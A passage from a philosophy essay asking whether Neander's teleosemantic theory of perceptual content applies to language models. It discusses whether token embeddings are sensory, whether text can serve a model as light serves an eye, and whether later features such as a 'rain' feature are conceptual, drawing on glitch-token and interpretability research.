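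Others treat the input itself as the sense. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, call tokens the "eye" of current language models because tokenization determines which patterns in language a model can learn from. Tokenization leaves out much of what people see on a page. ChatGPT can't perceive the shape of the letter c, for example, although a user can describe it as a circle with a segment missing. Zimmerman and her colleagues present their broader claims as interpretations and conjectures. Their argument establishes that everything a text-trained model learns has to pass through its tokens, but this covers only the first of Chalmers's strands. Limiting what can enter a system isn't enough to make something a sense organ, since a mail slot does the same for a house.

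### The demand for contact with the world

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols in an AI system could come to mean anything. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, he argues that a learner grounds words directly by learning categories through trial and error. The learner acts on things, gets corrected, and comes to detect the features that distinguish members of a category from nonmembers. Harnad emphasizes motor action because receiving inputs and naming them is not enough. A person who has grounded perhaps a thousand words this way could in principle learn the rest from definitions. In Harnad's view, a language model has not grounded any set of words it could start from in this way, and it succeeds by recombining text written by people who have.

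Training a language model involves trial, error and correction, but the model is right or wrong about text, whereas Harnad requires doing the right thing with actual cats or rain. More basically, the embedding table has nothing to detect, because the tokenizer has already identified the token "cat" by exact matching. Harnad's learner has to discover what makes something a cat.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) contains a thought experiment that falls between these two cases. A brain implant records everything a person senses and does over a lifetime. Engineers cut the recording into clips of, say, five seconds, encode each clip as a list of numbers, and train a network to predict the next list. Like a language model, this network receives lists of numbers and learns by prediction. But its lists come from recorded light, sound and movement, and its linguistic states would be closely linked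 to sensory and motor states, unlike those of a text-only model. Harnad's requirement would presumably exclude even this network, because it learns from a record of someone else's actions and never acts itself.

Neander's theory requires much less than Harnad's. It does not require experience, since most of her examples are unconscious brain states. Only CDAT, her extension of CT to systems whose states mirror relations among the things they respond to, requires analog representation. Martínez explains that Neander contrasts "analog" with "arbitrary", not "digital", so a digital camera could have analog states in her sense, but token numbers could not be analog. CT does not mention movement, but action matters indirectly, because evolution could not have favored the toad's response to wormlike things if the toad had never acted on that response.

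CT requires a system that responds to something and has the function of doing so. According to Martínez, Neander had in mind the states that make a person's perceptions faithful, illusory or hallucinatory, along with lower-level states such as those that track the orientation of edges. This suggests looking for a sense where something like an illusion is possible.

### Applying CT to the table

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the input stage is a sensory system. Let S be the tokenizer and the table together, and let R be the event of fetching the row (1, 1). CT then gives the following result:

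> Fetching (1, 1) has the content *there's the token "rain"* if and only if the input stage has the function of fetching (1, 1) in response to the token "rain", and of doing so because it is that token.

A token's embedding row is the same at every position, so it doesn't determine where the token is. The location depends on the row's place in the sequence, whereas with Neander's RED it depends on which cells are active. The row and its place together give a content like *the token "rain" is here*.

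The string "rain" causes the number 3, which causes the row to be fetched, so CT might allow the content to be about either the string or the number. Under Neander's distality principle, it is about the string, because the input stage responds to the string by responding to the number, and not the reverse. This is a welcome result, because the toy case showed that the number could have been anything.

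The condition that the response occur because of the token rules out more interesting contents, such as wet weather, which affects the table only by changing the text. The table returns (1, 1) for "rain" in a weather report, in a lie about the weather, in "a rain of arrows" and in a phrasebook. If a transcription program mistakenly writes "reign" for "rain", the table correctly returns the row for "reign", because that is the word in the text.

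Letters affect the state only through the tokens they form. The word "train" contains the letters of "rain" in order, but if "train" is a single token, the model does not look up the row for "rain". So the state represents a unit that exists only relative to a tokenizer's rules. This is an odd thing to represent, though perhaps no odder than the content that CT gives the toad. The dependence on tokens also explains why counting letters can be hard for a model. The vector (1, 1) does not encode that "rain" has four letters, so the model has to learn that from other text.

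### Whether the state could be mistaken

A state that represents something must be capable of error, and an embedding lookup makes no errors in ordinary use. The tokenizer matches strings exactly, and the same token ID always fetches the same row. The toad's midbrain, by contrast, has to work from noisy and partial signals. But CT does not require errors to be common, only a function that the system could fail to perform, and the input stage might fail in several ways.

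#### Corrupted memory and mismatched tables

Computers store the sign of a number as a single bit. If a fault flips that bit for the first number in the row for "cat", the row changes from (−1, 1) to (1, 1), which is the row for "rain". The next layer then receives for "cat" what it should receive for "rain". On CT this is a misrepresentation, and it fairly closely resembles what happens when an experimenter uses an electrode to make a toad's worm-detecting cells fire.

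Real rows are so long that one flipped bit would hardly ever turn one row into another. It would produce a list that belongs to no token, and what CT implies then depends on how we sort events into types. If the type is "whatever the second row contains", the damaged row still has the content *there's the token "cat"*, and is correct. If the type is a list of particular values, the damaged list belongs to no type with a function, and so has no content. An Umeå University talk on applying teleosemantics to Word2Vec, an early method for learning word embeddings, lists this among its topics, as the question of how to individuate the vehicles of representation in neural networks. (A vehicle is the physical or computational item that has a content.)

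A more realistic fault occurs when someone runs a model with the wrong tokenizer. In the toy case, this renumbers the tokens without reordering the rows. "The rain" becomes 2 and 1, and the model fetches (−1, 1) and (0, 2), which are the rows for "cat" and "the". Every state is mistaken, although no component is broken. These two faults show that the content *the token "rain" is here* can be false, which is all that CT strictly requires.

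#### Odd splits

The same string can often be split in more than one way. Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rules that produced some troublesome tokens, including "rastructure". The tokenizer then split "Infrastructure" into three tokens instead of one, and the model failed a test it had passed before.

This was not a perceptual error, because each of the three rows was the right row for its piece, and each piece was in the text. If the tokenizer has the function of splitting text as it did during training, it malfunctioned, but without producing a false state. The later layers had learned to use the single row and could not use the three rows as well.

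#### Tokens that training hardly touched

Some tokens, called glitch tokens, produce bizarre behavior whenever they occur. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp". In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Sander Land and Max Bartolo trace them to differences between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model. A string that was common in the first may be almost or entirely missing from the second, so its embedding gets little or no training. If the model has separate tables for input and output, the input embedding of an absent token stays near its random starting values, or shrinks under weight decay, a training rule that pulls weights toward zero. Land and Bartolo found that severely under-trained tokens typically make up between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary.

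Researchers can look for such rows directly. *MUTANT* (2025), a paper on tokenizers for several languages, describes adding dummy tokens that never occurred in the training data, averaging their rows, and looking for real tokens whose rows were close to that average. According to a passage from Lennart Finke's analysis quoted on Hacker News, about 936 rows in gpt-oss, just under half a percent of the vocabulary, are unusually short, meaning their numbers are close to zero. Finke took this to mean that the tokens probably never occurred in training. But a commenter on the forum version, *What gpt-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, warns that many factors affect a row's length, and that the inference assumes separate input and output tables and a particular use of weight decay.

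Other estimates of glitch tokens are much higher, but they measure something broader. Tang and colleagues asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters, and on average 14.88% of tokens failed at least one test. Between 15% and 29% of the failures were on counting alone, which is hard for reasons unrelated to missing training. Not all strange output comes from a bad embedding row, either. Tang and colleagues cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a report about Claude Opus 5, but it concerns an ordinary phrase, "see the below", and its author suspects that the model treats the phrase as an unfinished prompt and completes it.

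Still, some failures clearly begin at the input. When Tang and colleagues asked a model about "fortawesome", which is a single token, it described a game about building forts. When they typed "fort awesome", it correctly described a library of icons. Without changing the text or the weights, they then replaced each glitch token's ID with the IDs of other tokens that spell the same string. This fixed 85% of the failures on the three tests. Some of that improvement may have come from the tests themselves, since short pieces are easier to spell. But accuracy on questions about what the tokens name also rose, from 43.7% to 69.3% across five models. So in many cases the models had learned about the thing, but the glitch token's embedding did not make that knowledge available.

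None of this is misrepresentation by CT's standard. The text contained "fortawesome" and the model fetched the row for that token, so the content *the token "fortawesome" is here* was true. The error came later, when the other layers processed the row as if it belonged to something else.

Finke also asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The embedding row seems to have carried roughly the right meaning without identifying the string. A person who made this mistake after glancing at a sign would have misread it, but GPT-5's lookup found the right row, whatever else went wrong.

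A token that never occurred in training is closer to a blind spot than to an illusion. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) explains glitch tokens as tokens that occur too rarely to form stable embeddings, and the method in *MUTANT* works because untrained embeddings tend to resemble each other. The later layers therefore receive nearly the same embedding for many different strings and have little information to distinguish them.

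### Two sources of function

Whether an untrained row has any content depends on where its function comes from. Engineers designed the lookup to fetch the third row when it receives the number 3, so it had this function before training, when every row was random. If this designed function determines content, a model that had never processed text would already have states with contents such as *the token "rain" is here*, and an untrained token's row would have content as definite as a common token's.

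Few people would call an embedding lookup perception. A supermarket scanner works in much the same way, reading a number from a barcode and fetching a row from a price list. It can misread a label, and it has the function of responding to labels, but nobody thinks it perceives the products. Its readings have content, if at all, because of what its makers and users intend. Neander set out to explain original intentionality, so a function that rests on the engineers' intentions doesn't help. An advocate could say that developers copy lookup tables from one model to the next because the tables work, which is a kind of cultural selection, but then even an untrained table would have content, and so would the scanner.

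The software fixes which row a token fetches, but training affects what that row contains. Suppose that (1, 1) became the row for "rain" because adjustments in that direction improved the model's predictions about the words that follow "rain". *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares this process to natural selection and describes the trained weights as encoding the functions for which training selected them. The comparison is disputed, and the Umeå talk raises the related question of how far designers' intentions determine an artifact's function.

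If training does count, the input stage can have a response function in Neander's sense, because it could have come to produce other lists in response to "rain", and training favored (1, 1). On CT, the content is still *the token "rain" is here*. It does not expand to whatever made the row useful, such as a connection with umbrellas and wet streets, for the same reason that the kimu's state means *red* and not safety from the snorf. Training favored (1, 1) because it helped with prediction, but the table was sensitive only to the token.

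The two kinds of function differ for under-trained tokens. For a string that never occurred in training, the lookup perfectly performs the function the engineers gave it. But training never favored producing this row in response to this string, so on the account that bases function on training, there is no function and therefore no content. A string that occurred five times is a borderline case. Biology has similar cases, because a new mutation has no selected function when it first appears, and nobody can name the generation in which it acquires one.

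### What follows from calling embeddings sensory

Calling the embeddings sensory satisfies the "if" clause of CT. This has some value, because the model then has states with definite contents that can be false and do not depend on anyone's labels. It then also has perceptual states of its own, such as states that represent the tokens "pouring" and "Bergen", from which the rain feature might derive its content.

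But this requires a very undemanding notion of a sense. If responding to outside input is enough, the scanner has a sense too. Requiring that states vary in step with what they represent would exclude the scanner, but it would also exclude the step from string to number, though perhaps not the pattern among the trained rows. Harnad's requirement would exclude the whole input stage. Neander's theory gives no way to choose between these options, so someone who calls embeddings sensory in order to apply CT is making that choice without support from the theory.

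The resulting contents are also all about text. When the correspondent in Bergen reports rain on a dry day, every embedding is correct, because the tokens are there. A mistake about the weather would have to occur somewhere else in the model, and CT could recognize it only if the model could respond to the world by responding to text, as an eye responds to objects by responding to light.

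## Whether text can stand to a model as light stands to an eye

An eye responds to a cow by responding to the light that the cow reflects, and on Neander's theory the resulting state is still about the cow. A text-trained model has no contact with rain, but people who saw rain wrote much of the text about rain that it processes. The layers that compute the rain feature might therefore respond to rain by responding to text. If they have the function of doing so, then under CT the feature could be about the weather in Bergen, and that content would take priority over content about words under the distality principle.

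Under this proposal, CT stays as Neander wrote it, but text is a medium through which a model might perceive other things. In the argument about token embeddings, text was the thing perceived.

### Text as a perceptual signal

Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, defends much of this proposal. On Yetman's account, perception begins with receptivity to a source of signal in the environment, such as light waves, pressure waves or airborne chemicals. An agent receptive to such a source can, with further processing, perceive the world through it. Yetman claims that human-written text carries enough information about the world to be a possible source, and that recent language models are receptive to it in the right way.

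Yetman says these claims do not imply that language models perceive. A retina is receptive to light, but seeing takes further processing, and Yetman's argument doesn't show that models do any equivalent processing. Yetman concludes just that a system could ground its symbols with text as its only input. Since CT covers only sensory-perceptual representations, someone could accept both of Yetman's claims and still doubt that CT applies to the rain feature.

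Models can recover facts their training text never states, which is one reason to think they are receptive to more than words. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, discusses an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small model on transcripts of the board game Othello. The transcripts were lists of moves, such as A4 or E6, with nothing about the rules or the board. At its best the model chose a legal move 99.99% of the time. The researchers then retrained it without a quarter of the possible games and tested it on the full range, and it still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time. Memorizing sequences could not explain this. But Othello is an unusually favorable case, because the moves determine exactly where every piece is, whereas a report of rain does not determine the weather.

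Text also carries traces of how things look and sound. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) found in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* that prompting a text-only model to "see" or "hear" makes its internal states more similar to those of networks built for images or audio.

Millikan goes further than Yetman and holds that understanding language is a form of perception. Rain sounds different on a roof, on snow and on water, and in her view it has yet another sound when a person says "It's raining!" She argues in *Direct Perception Through Language* that a sign of a sign of something is also a sign of that thing. In her house, a certain hum means that the dehumidifier has come on, which means that a power cut is over. A child could hear the hum as the sound of the power returning without knowing about the dehumidifier. If she is right, a model could register rain through words without also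 representing the words.

### The rain feature in numbers

Suppose that it rains in Bergen on half of all days. A correspondent reports on the weather every day and is right 90% of the time, on wet and dry days alike. The rain feature matches the report 95% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the correspondent's. Over 1,000 days, the results would be:

| Report | Feature | Days | Feature right about the report? | Feature right about the weather? |
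|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Matches the report | 855 | Yes | Yes |
| True | Doesn't match | 45 | No | No |
| False | Matches the report | 95 | Yes | No |
| False | Doesn't match | 5 | No | Yes |

The feature matches the weather on 860 days, or 86% of the time:

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

The second term covers the five days on which two errors cancel. The feature is mistaken on 50 days if it is about the report, and on 140 days if it is about the weather.

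Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

*H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. Both are in bits. A question with two equally likely answers has an uncertainty of exactly 1 bit. If a signal gives the right answer with probability *p*, whichever answer is right, the remaining uncertainty is

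$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The amounts of information are therefore

$$I(\text{feature};\text{report}) = 1 - h(0.95) \approx 0.71$$

$$I(\text{feature};\text{rain}) = 1 - h(0.86) \approx 0.42$$

So the feature carries more information about the report than about the rain. By the same formula, the report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the rain.

Improving the feature would not reverse this order. The data-processing inequality is a theorem about chains in which each link affects the next and there is no other route from one end to the other. Processing a signal can preserve the information it carries about its source, or lose some, but cannot add any. For the chain from rain to report to feature, this gives

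$$I(\text{feature};\text{rain}) \le I(\text{feature};\text{report}) \quad\text{and}\quad I(\text{feature};\text{rain}) \le I(\text{report};\text{rain})$$

A feature that matched the report every time would carry a full bit about the report and still only 0.53 bits about the rain.

Any theory on which a state represents whatever it carries most information about will therefore favor the nearer link. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, call this the wrong distality attribution problem. Their example is the fusiform face area, a brain region that scientists usually take to represent faces. Its activity probably correlates even better with that of cells earlier in the visual pathway, so such a theory would imply that the area represents those cells.

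Yetman's own account of representation requires only some information about the thing represented, which avoids that result but doesn't settle whether a feature represents rain or reports of rain. The account also requires the system to use the information to produce robust behavior related to the thing represented, but making "umbrella" more probable is related both to rain and to reports of rain. Yetman deliberately stays neutral on whether models represent text or the world.

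### Whether the inequality troubles eyes equally

Martínez uses the inequality against Neander's account of the toad. If a single causal chain runs from the worm through the light to the T5.2 cells, the cells carry at least as much information about the light as about the worm's visible features. Neander can answer that by "information" she means only causation, so amounts of information play no part in her theory. But Martínez points out that she sometimes rejects a candidate content because the toad can detect it only approximately. The toad is then better at detecting patterns of light than at detecting worm-shaped things, so this test would rule out the content she favors.

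Neander also has a test for which property of a thing a system responds to, which Balthazar sets out in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*. The toad's cells respond to shape and motion rather than to food, because they would fire at a moving strip of cardboard and would not fire at food with the wrong shape. The test compares properties of one thing, such as a worm's shape and its food value, and not links in a causal chain, so it is no special objection to text. If we used it to compare links, the rain feature would seem to respond to reports, since it would become active at a false report on a dry day and not at unreported rain. But the same reasoning would show that the toad's cells respond to light, since they would fire at a projected image and not at a worm in the dark.

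The inequality applies to both eyes and language models, but the amount of information lost differs. Suppose that in good light the pattern at the toad's eye matches the presence of a worm 99.9% of the time, and that the cells match the pattern 95% of the time. If worms are present half the time, the cells carry 0.714 bits about the light and 0.710 about the worm. The gap is 0.004 bits, compared with 0.30 for the rain feature. These figures are invented, but light plainly transmits information more reliably than correspondents do. A theory of perception could require a minimum amount of information, but neither Neander's theory nor Yetman's argument does.

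Artiga and Sebastián suggest that functions, like Neander's distality principle, could assign more distant content than correlations do. They also observe that information would then contribute little to determining content. On this approach, the eye and the model differ only if their functions differ.

### Writers in the chain

No one decides how light reflects from a cow, but a report of rain comes from a person who sees the rain, forms a belief and chooses words. The writer's belief is therefore a candidate for what a feature learned from text represents, and it has no counterpart in vision.

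The distality principle would make the feature about the rain rather than the belief, provided the model has the function of responding to rain. But the principle can also assign contents that are too distant. Garson describes an example from Peter Schulte in which insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads evolved to snap at red insects because toads need potassium. Neander's principle then seems to make the toad's state about potassium, although she wanted perceptual contents to be visible properties. In the case of text, the causal chain also continues past the rain to the weather front that caused it.

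A defender can reply, with Millikan, that a chain isn't broken just because one of its links has a mind. Pierre Jacob, in *Is verbal understanding an extended form of perception*, gives several reasons for doubt. Someone who sees a cup on a table also sees its size, its color and where it is in relation to them, but someone who hears "There is a cup on the table" learns none of this. People can also understand claims about things nobody could perceive, such as that there is no greatest integer. And a speaker in Paris who says "It is raining" on the phone may mean that it is raining in Chicago, so the listener has to work out what the speaker has in mind, which isn't necessary for seeing a cup.

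These objections count against the claim that *all* understanding is perception. Someone defending the rain feature needs only reports of perceptible things that name the place. CT doesn't require rich contents either, and the toad's state is not rich. Osorio-Kupferblum's *Hearing it rain* makes a point about richness that is harder to answer. Someone who hears a dog bark can notice that it is agitated, or hoarse, or has got into the kitchen. The sentence "A dog is barking" supports none of these beliefs. An eye also discards most of what reaches it, but with text, the writer discards most of the scene before the model receives anything.

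Writers also introduce shared errors. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reports the view that a language model approximates the collective model of the world that a community's communication encodes. If so, when a whole community is wrong about something, its text will be wrong in the same way, and the model will have nothing to correct the error with. Visual illusions are systematic too, but the light from a table doesn't depend on what people believe about tables.

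### False, invented and machine-written text

Deception also occurs in vision. The dronefly is harmless but looks like a honeybee, and predators avoid both. Artiga and Sebastián suppose that 60% of these insects are droneflies and that either kind is equally likely to trigger the same state in a predator. The state would then usually occur when there is no bee. They argue that it still represents bees, or something dangerous, because otherwise we could not explain why predators leave harmless food alone. By analogy, false reports need not stop the rain feature from being about rain.

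The analogy is of limited use to a follower of Neander, since CT probably gives the predator's visual state the content *something that looks like a bee*, which is true of droneflies. Invented text is also more common than the correspondent example allows for. If half of the passages come from novels, whose weather matches the real weather only by chance, the text matches the real weather 70% of the time and the feature matches it 68%. The feature still carries 0.71 bits about the text but only about 0.10 bits about the real weather.

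A model could recover some of the lost information by recognizing fiction. If another feature reliably marks which passages come from novels, the two features together carry about 0.21 bits about the weather. The visual system does something similar when it uses an object's surroundings to estimate the lighting. Model-written text reduces the information further. Some of it describes rain that never fell, and a summary of a real report adds another step between the weather and the text, which cannot increase the information about the weather.

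Invented text matters more for a feature's function than for the information it carries. Worms affected the toad's ancestors both through the light reaching their eyes and as food, and selection favored the response because of the food. Rain affects a text-trained model only through text. A defender of the theory can answer that one fall of rain may cause several words. If a diarist mentions rain in one paragraph and wet shoes in another, a feature that registers the rain helps predict the shoes. But rain in a novel also leads to wet shoes, so the feature is just as useful when no rain fell. Training would favor responding to the actual weather only where that weather affects later text, for example when a correction follows a false report.

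### Training, use and a second look

According to Balthazar, the normal cause of a state is the kind of cause that operated when selection gave the system its function. During training, a model's rain feature responds to documents that people wrote. When people use the model, much of the text it processes may be its own. If the model writes a story set in a storm, its own words activate the rain feature, though neither rain nor a writer's belief about rain led to them. If the feature is about the weather, it misrepresents the weather throughout the story.

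This is odd, but it doesn't defeat the comparison between text and light. A film of rain puts a visual system into the same states as a real shower does, without deceiving the viewer. It also matters little that training usually ends before use begins, since a living toad took no part in the events that gave its visual system its function.

A larger difference is that perceivers can move to get new information. The toad turns toward the worm and gets a new image of it, and a person who isn't sure whether it is raining can put a hand out of the window. A model can attend to earlier tokens again, but processing a false report twice doesn't show that it's false.

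More reports can partly substitute for a second look. Suppose three correspondents write independently, each right on 90% of days, and the feature always matches the majority. It matches the weather on 97.2% of days and any one correspondent on only 91%, so it carries about 0.82 bits about the weather and 0.56 about any single report. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the feature carries a full bit about the three reports together. Real correspondents copy from each other, which reduces the gain. The model also can't seek a fourth report unless developers connect it to something like a weather service.

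It isn't clear that perception requires the ability to look again, since a person can see a single flash of lightning. In *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, Adams and Maher argue for a related requirement, that a system has original intentionality only if it can change its own behavior when it is inaccurate. An open window that should be shut doesn't meet this standard, because someone else has to shut it. During training, the optimization algorithm changes the model in response to errors, and after release usually nothing does. But Adams and Maher also deny that the mechanisms of human vision, taken by themselves, meet the standard, so it would exclude much of what Neander's theory is meant to cover.

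### Perceptual constancy

One way to draw a clear line between perceiving and merely responding is to use perceptual constancy, the ability to keep track of one thing while the signals from it vary. A square table casts a different image on the retina from every angle, but people see one unchanging shape. A worm one centimeter tall covers 2 degrees of a toad's visual field from far away and 32 degrees from close up, and it triggers the toad's T5.2 cells in both cases.

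Any single retinal image could have come from many different objects. The visual system handles this ambiguity by relying on regularities in its environment, such as the fact that few tables change shape as people walk around them. It does this without reasoning. When an unusual object breaks the regularity, the system produces an inaccurate state.

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge argued that constancy is necessary and sufficient for perceptual representation. He used this claim against teleosemantics, which he thought applied the notion of representation far too widely. de Sá Pereira (2023), in *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*, gives the example of Dretske's magnetic bacteria. On Burge's view, the bacteria only register information about the magnetic field, and saying that they represent oxygen-free water explains nothing more. Burge also held that usefulness differs from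 accuracy, since a fast, inaccurate response can serve an animal well.

Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, replied that teleosemantics can incorporate perceptual constancy. His account combines some of Burge's insights with a theory that, like Neander's, starts from the system that produces a state. This would fill a gap in CT, which has no test for what counts as perceptual. In later work he also used constancy to solve the problem of distal content. Many different retinal images cause the toad's cells to fire, so no one type of image is their normal cause, but the normal cases have the worm in common.

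Garson objects that Schulte's argument would support a wider condition, which Dretske had already proposed. This condition requires only that many kinds of input lead to one inner state, whether they come through one sense or several. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022), Schulte replies that Garson's criticisms fail. The wider condition would be easier for a language model to meet, since it doesn't require the inputs to belong to a recognized sense.

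Adams and Maher dispute the link between constancy and representation. Shivering has the function of indicating that the body is too cold, and it can occur when the body is warm, but Burge doesn't count it as a representation. The relevant difference seems to be that constancy mechanisms indicate something farther away, but Adams and Maher see no reason why distance should make a response a representation. According to de Sá Pereira, even Ned Block, who agrees with Burge on most of these questions, doubts that genuine perception involves constancies.

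Balthazar accepts constancy but denies that it rules out proximal contents. He imagines a white surface next to a gray one that reflects half as much light. Under strong light the eye receives 6 units from the white surface and 3 from the gray one. When the light dims by half, it receives 3 and 1.5. A visual system could see the white surface as white both times by following the rule that the brightest region is white. The amounts of light change, but the white surface's region is the brightest in both cases, and being the brightest region is a property of the incoming light. So constancy doesn't settle whether the visual state is about the surface or about a relation within the light.

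The three correspondents are a textual version of this case. No single report is present every time the feature correctly represents the weather, but most of the reports are of rain every time, and that is a fact about the text.

### Features that survive rewording and translation

The closest analog of perceptual constancy in a language model would be a feature that stays active when the same subject is described in different words. "It is pouring in Bergen" and "Il pleut à Bergen" both report rain in Bergen but share almost no tokens, much as a near worm and a far one cast different images on the retina.

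Some features survive rewording. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) searched for features linked to five personality traits, using 500 pairs of contrasting texts for each trait. A second model then paraphrased every text, and the researchers repeated the search. The chosen features still passed the original thresholds. The extraversion feature was active in 446 of the texts that expressed the trait and 148 of those that did not. The openness feature was much weaker, at 208 and 113, so it was inactive in more than half of the texts that expressed openness.

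*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested whether a feature's effect on a model's output persists when the surrounding words change. The model had to work out which person in a sentence received an object, and some of its features each favored a particular name. Removing a feature lowered the model's score for the right answer by 0.89 on average in the original sentences and by 0.79 in versions with different places and objects. The effect grew slightly for some names and shrank for others. Because the names stayed the same, this is more like recognizing a face against a new background than from a new angle.

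The evidence across languages is mixed. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that equivalent sentences in different languages produce similar states in a model's middle layers, and that these states diverge near the output. But it cites another finding that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its own script activates a largely different set of the features associated with that language. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) notes that transfer between Hindi and Urdu, similar languages with different scripts, is possible but imperfect, partly because their vocabularies differ.

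Imperfect constancy would not by itself disqualify a model. Adams and Maher emphasize that constancy mechanisms are also incomplete in healthy vision, where they often produce a compromise between the properties of the object and those of its image.

A more serious question is what the shared features track. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the features that six languages shared most consistently just before a model gave a numerical answer. Some responded to the period or colon before the answer, and some to the word that introduced it, such as "is" in English or "ist" in German. Others responded to the start of a new step. These features are constant across languages, but they track the structure of a text, and nothing outside the text stays constant for them to represent.

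If the rain feature responded to both the English sentence and the French one, that would be evidence against the content *these words have occurred*, because the two sentences make the same claim in different words. It would not show whether the feature represents the claim or the weather, since a false report of rain activates the feature in either language. Paraphrase and translation change the wording but keep the claim the same, so they can show constancy only for claims.

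A test of whether a feature tracks the weather would have to vary what people claim while holding the weather fixed. The texts might include a truthful report of rain, a diary entry about wet shoes and an abandoned cricket match, and a story in which one character says that it's dry and another catches him lying. A feature that was active in all of these, and inactive when a character falsely claimed that it was raining, would be separating the weather from reports of it, much as vision separates a surface's color from the lighting. Balthazar's objection would still apply, because the model would be using relations among the sentences to do this, but the objection applies equally to the eye.

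## Whether features in later layers are perceptual or conceptual

Someone who sees wet umbrellas and concludes that it is raining starts from perception and ends with a thought. A language model might do something similar. Even if its token embeddings are a kind of sensory input, a feature for rain that arises in later layers might be more like a thought. Neander offered her theory only for nonconceptual states, so it might not apply to that feature.

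The number of layers before a feature doesn't settle whether it is perceptual or conceptual, because perception also takes many steps, even in a toad. The definition of "nonconceptual" doesn't settle this directly either, because it refers to the concepts a creature has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on nonconceptual content separates this definition, which concerns states, from a claim about the nature of their contents, though it suggests that each implies the other. Either way, we need some idea of what it would mean for a language model to have a concept.

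### Signs of a concept

A representation can sort things into categories without being a concept. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on concepts defines them as representations that refer to things and serve as recombinable elements of deliberate, conscious thought. It gives the example of English speakers, who hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/ but don't need a representation of /r/ that can figure in deliberate thinking to hear it. The rain feature separates passages about rain from other passages, and on that evidence it might be no more conceptual than a heard phoneme.

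A better sign that a state is conceptual is that it can be active when nothing present matches it, as when people think about rain on a dry day. Shea (2022) points out that research has concentrated on categorization, which starts with a stimulus, although episodes that start with a thought are equally important. People think in order to draw new consequences from what they know or to work out what to do. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp holds that a creature that perceives and acts but can't think about anything absent has no concepts.

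People can also recombine concepts. Gareth Evans's generality constraint holds that a person who can think that Bergen is wet, and who has a conception of being expensive, must be able to think that Bergen is expensive. Recombining lets a person use one concept, such as RAIN, to plan a walk, explain a flood and follow a poem. Nicholas Shea's *Concepts at the Interface* (2024) describes concepts as supporting reasoning on any subject while drawing on special-purpose systems for sensation, movement and emotion.

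Finally, a concept doesn't depend on one format of input, since seeing rain, hearing it and reading about it all bring the same concept to mind. Some psychologists would qualify this, because they think concepts are simulations of sensing and moving. The strong version of that view is hard to reconcile with the fact that patients who have lost the relevant motor abilities can still name a picture of a hammer and say what it is for.

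Independence from stimuli is the most contested of these signs. In *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition*, Quilty-Dunn (2020) argues that a concept is a symbol stored in the mind, and that using it also requires other mental machinery. A creature might identify an object with a symbol but have too little working memory to keep the symbol active once the object is gone. If a chip that added memory would let it think about absent objects with the same symbol, the creature apparently already had the concept. Camp treats concepts as abilities, so she could answer that the chip gives the creature a concept it lacked. Quilty-Dunn replies that this reverses the order of explanation, because having concepts is supposed to explain the abilities.

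The same reasoning weakens the case for requiring recombination, and Camp herself allows that psychological trauma could block recombination without destroying the concept. Quilty-Dunn still accepts that such abilities can be excellent evidence of concepts, and the signs can serve as evidence in this way for language models. He also thinks perception itself produces conceptual representations, in children and animals as well as adults. If he is right, finding that a feature is perceptual doesn't show that it is nonconceptual.

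### A step that the text leaves out

Some of the most detailed experiments on later features are in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate part of the model's computation using 30 million features that were easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others and diagrammed the steps from prompt to answer. They treated the diagram as a hypothesis and tested it by changing activations in the original model.

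One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". According to the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital to produce the answer. A shortcut operated alongside this route. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital led it to give a completion that wasn't a capital.

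The researchers then ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so it does use the intermediate step.

The Texas features were active without a matching stimulus, since the word "Texas" does not occur in the prompt. This is weaker evidence of a concept than it seems, because the features still depended on "Dallas", and vision also represents things that the retinal image leaves out, such as a table's constant shape. The kind of information the features gave access to looks more conceptual. The Open Encyclopedia's example of a stored belief that comes with a concept is that Paris is the capital of France, and the Texas features led to the same kind of fact.

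Strict stimulus independence seems too demanding a test for whether a feature is conceptual. No feature in any language model would pass, since the model computes nothing without text to process. A person's thoughts while reading a novel also depend on the page from moment to moment, and they are still thoughts. A fairer test is whether the same feature is active both when its word is present and when it isn't.

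### Words chosen in advance

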